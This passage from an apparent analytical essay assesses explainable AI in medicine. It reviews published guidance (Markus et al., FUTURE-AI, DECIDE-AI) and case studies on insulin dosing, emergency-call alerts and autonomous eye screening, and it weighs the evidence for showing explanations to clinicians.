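Having time to check doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a system that shows how a patient's risk has changed and which factors matter most, and gives a written recommendation. Sixteen kidney specialists and obstetricians reported less mental workload and more confidence than in the baseline condition, but their accuracy was about the same. Senior clinicians explored the data more and took slightly longer, while juniors used the system mainly to structure their analysis. Under the procedure, the lower workload would count as a benefit, but greater confidence has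 little value unless accuracy rises too.

### How published guidance compares

Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, offer a procedure for choosing an explanation method. The developer first weighs explainability against predictive performance. She picks the most accurate model if explainability is unimportant and a readable one if it is essential. If it matters but is not essential, she checks whether a complex model predicts better, and uses a post hoc explanation only if it does. She then decides whether faithfulness or ease of understanding matters more. Markus et al. favour a surrogate for checking a model, and attributions or examples for discussing a decision with patients or colleagues.

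This order is sensible for a developer, and any assessment should include the comparison with a readable model. But the framework has no separate question about urgency or the algorithm's role. A developer could consider both when judging how important explainability is, though nothing prompts her to. If she considered only how serious an error would be, she would choose the same method for a live emergency call and for a review of last month's recordings.

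The framework also ends once a type of explanation is chosen, before anyone knows whether it helps, although Markus and colleagues want tests with people before deployment. They found no quantitative measure of faithfulness for explanations based on examples, so a hospital that wants to show similar patients may have to design its own test. They also say their framework still needs evaluation in practice. So do the six steps above, since their logical order doesn't prove that hospitals will make better choices by following them.

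*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) presents 30 recommendations, agreed on by 117 experts from 50 countries, for the whole life of a medical AI system. Two concern explainability. Developers should establish with users whether the system needs explanations, what the explanations are for, which method is suitable and what could go wrong, such as over-reliance. They should then evaluate the explanations, first by computing how correct they are and then by testing their effect on users.

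The ratings give too little weight to evaluating the explanation. Even for systems ready for use with patients, this step is only "recommended", while defining the need is "highly recommended". Only four of the 30 recommendations have the lower rating at that stage. A developer could therefore follow every "highly recommended" item and still sell an explanation that nobody had tested separately.

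Some of the examples are also doubtful. To detect over-reliance, Lekadir and colleagues suggest measuring clinicians' confidence, or their performance with and without the AI tool. Comparing performance in this way doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. They also suggest giving patients lists of important features, which patients could easily misread. Elsewhere they ask developers to define the clinical setting and how humans will oversee the system, but the steps on explainability mention neither urgency nor the algorithm's role.

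DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for early studies of AI decision support in live clinical use. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it focuses on clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. The checklist reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers have to describe the medical problem, current practice, the intended patients and users, and the system's planned place in their care. If a study reports these things properly, a hospital could use it to answer many of the questions in the first two steps.

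But Lekadir and colleagues point out that a reporting guideline doesn't tell developers what to build. Researchers could describe their study perfectly but have shown every participant the explanation, so its added value would remain unknown. CONSORT-AI, the equivalent guideline for randomised trials, also covers error analysis and how people interact with the system, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*. An error analysis would be especially useful if it showed how clinicians responded to wrong advice.

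### Insulin doses at Zhongshan Hospital

Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai has used an AI system to recommend insulin doses since December 2022. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and an experiment with its explanations. A neural network calculates doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes from their blood glucose, recent insulin doses, other drugs and test results. The doctor sees the dose and can click to see a list of the ten items that contributed most to it.

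The list comes from an extension of Shapley values that credits pairs of inputs as well as single ones. At first, the list sometimes contradicted medical knowledge. For example, one patient's insulin before lunch had fallen from 6 to 3 units, and his glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. A doctor would expect this combination to raise the next dose, but the explanation showed it lowering the dose.

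Three specialists therefore worked with the engineers to turn medical knowledge into rules for the explanations. The program still fits each explanation to the network's outputs, but it now penalizes those that break a rule. After this change, the explanation showed the lunchtime combination raising the dose. In a blinded review of 40 cases, the share of items that specialists judged correct in content, direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

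This is a risky way to improve an explanation, because the rules changed the list but not the dosing network. If the network was lowering the dose for a bad reason, the original explanation was a useful warning and the rules removed it. The specialists' ratings measure how closely the list resembles their own reasoning, not whether it is faithful to the network. He and colleagues also checked which inputs mattered most to the network overall. Earlier insulin doses were influential, broadly as the explanations suggested, but this can't confirm that any given item in a patient's list is right.

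In the experiment by He and colleagues, four junior and four senior clinicians chose doses for 40 patient records. They worked first without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with that dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. The researchers compared the clinicians' doses with those of three diabetes specialists.

| | No AI | Dose only | Dose and explanation |
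|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The dose with an explanation was significantly better than no AI, but the dose alone was not. He and colleagues suggest that doctors may be unwilling to accept help from a black box and that explanations may sometimes be indispensable, but their figures don't really support this. Showing the dose reduced the error by 0.13 units and adding the explanation reduced it by a further 0.12, so the unexplained dose helped about as much as the explanation did. The difference between the explained and unexplained dose was not significant.

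A gain of 0.12 units would result if one dose in eight moved a whole unit closer to the specialists' choice. The share of doses that agreed with the specialists in direction and to within 20% rose from 81.9% to 84.8%. By the earlier sample-size formula, a study with separate groups would need about 2,600 independent decisions per group to detect a difference of that size, whereas in this study eight people reviewed 40 records.

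The explanation also always came last, as in the melanoma and pregnancy studies, and He et al. acknowledge that this order may have had a minor effect.

Accuracy improved significantly among the juniors but barely changed among the seniors. He and colleagues think this may be because the network learned from expert doses and the rules reflect how senior doctors reason, so the seniors had little to learn from the system. That is plausible, but with four people in each group, one unusual clinician could account for much of the difference.

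In a further test with ten cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with false ones by shuffling the items and their contributions. The benefit of the explanations shrank or reversed, especially for juniors, which suggests that clinicians paid some attention to the content. But the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, and losing confidence is a reasonable response to a nonsensical explanation. The test also kept the system's normal doses. For safety, it is more important to test how often doctors reject wrong doses that come with faithful explanations.

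The explanations are mainly for a junior doctor, to help her catch unsuitable doses. She usually has a minute to read them and makes the final decision, but her inexperience may make it hard to depart from the recommended dose. The team had already tested the dosing network in a proof-of-concept trial. The paper compares several explanation methods but doesn't compare the network with a readable dosing rule, which would be worth trying because the inputs are ordinary clinical measurements.

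For now, the explanation should be shown only to developers and auditors, mainly because it is uncertain whether the list is faithful to the model and the comparison with the unexplained dose was inconclusive. They should also see the version without the medical rules, which is more likely to expose faults. The decision is close, because the list is optional and the results lean in its favour. If the gain is real, junior doctors would miss out on it in the meantime.

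Two findings together would reverse the verdict. The developers would have to vary the inputs for individual patients and show that the network's doses change as the list implies. A randomised comparison would then have to show that juniors reject more wrong doses with the list than without it, and don't reject many more right ones.

### The Copenhagen alert

For the Copenhagen alert, the third and fifth steps count most. The dispatcher has only seconds to read, and nobody has validated an explanation.

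Here too, explanations should go only to developers and auditors, and to dispatchers when they review old calls. This conclusion is provisional because no trial has shown that explanations fail during live calls.

A cheap experiment could show whether a live version is worth developing. The service could ask dispatchers to sort 200 past alerts, half of them real, into real and false after a brief look at each transcript, with the influential phrases highlighted in a random half. If highlighting didn't help them in a quiet room, it would be unlikely to help during a call. If it did help, a live trial could follow. The verdict would change to recommending a short cue if dispatchers who saw the phrases in that trial recognised more arrests without acting on many more false alerts.

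### Autonomous eye screening

For clinicians, the assessment of autonomous screening for diabetic retinopathy can end at the second step. They take no part in the decision, so they don't need an explanation at the point of care. Patients and auditors still need the information described earlier.

This verdict is based on how the service works rather than on an experiment, so a change in the service could reverse it. If a clinic asked a nurse or doctor to confirm each result before the patient went home, that person would have a decision to make, and the clinic would have to go through the remaining steps. The clinic should add a marked photograph for patients if a randomised test shows that it raises attendance at specialist appointments.
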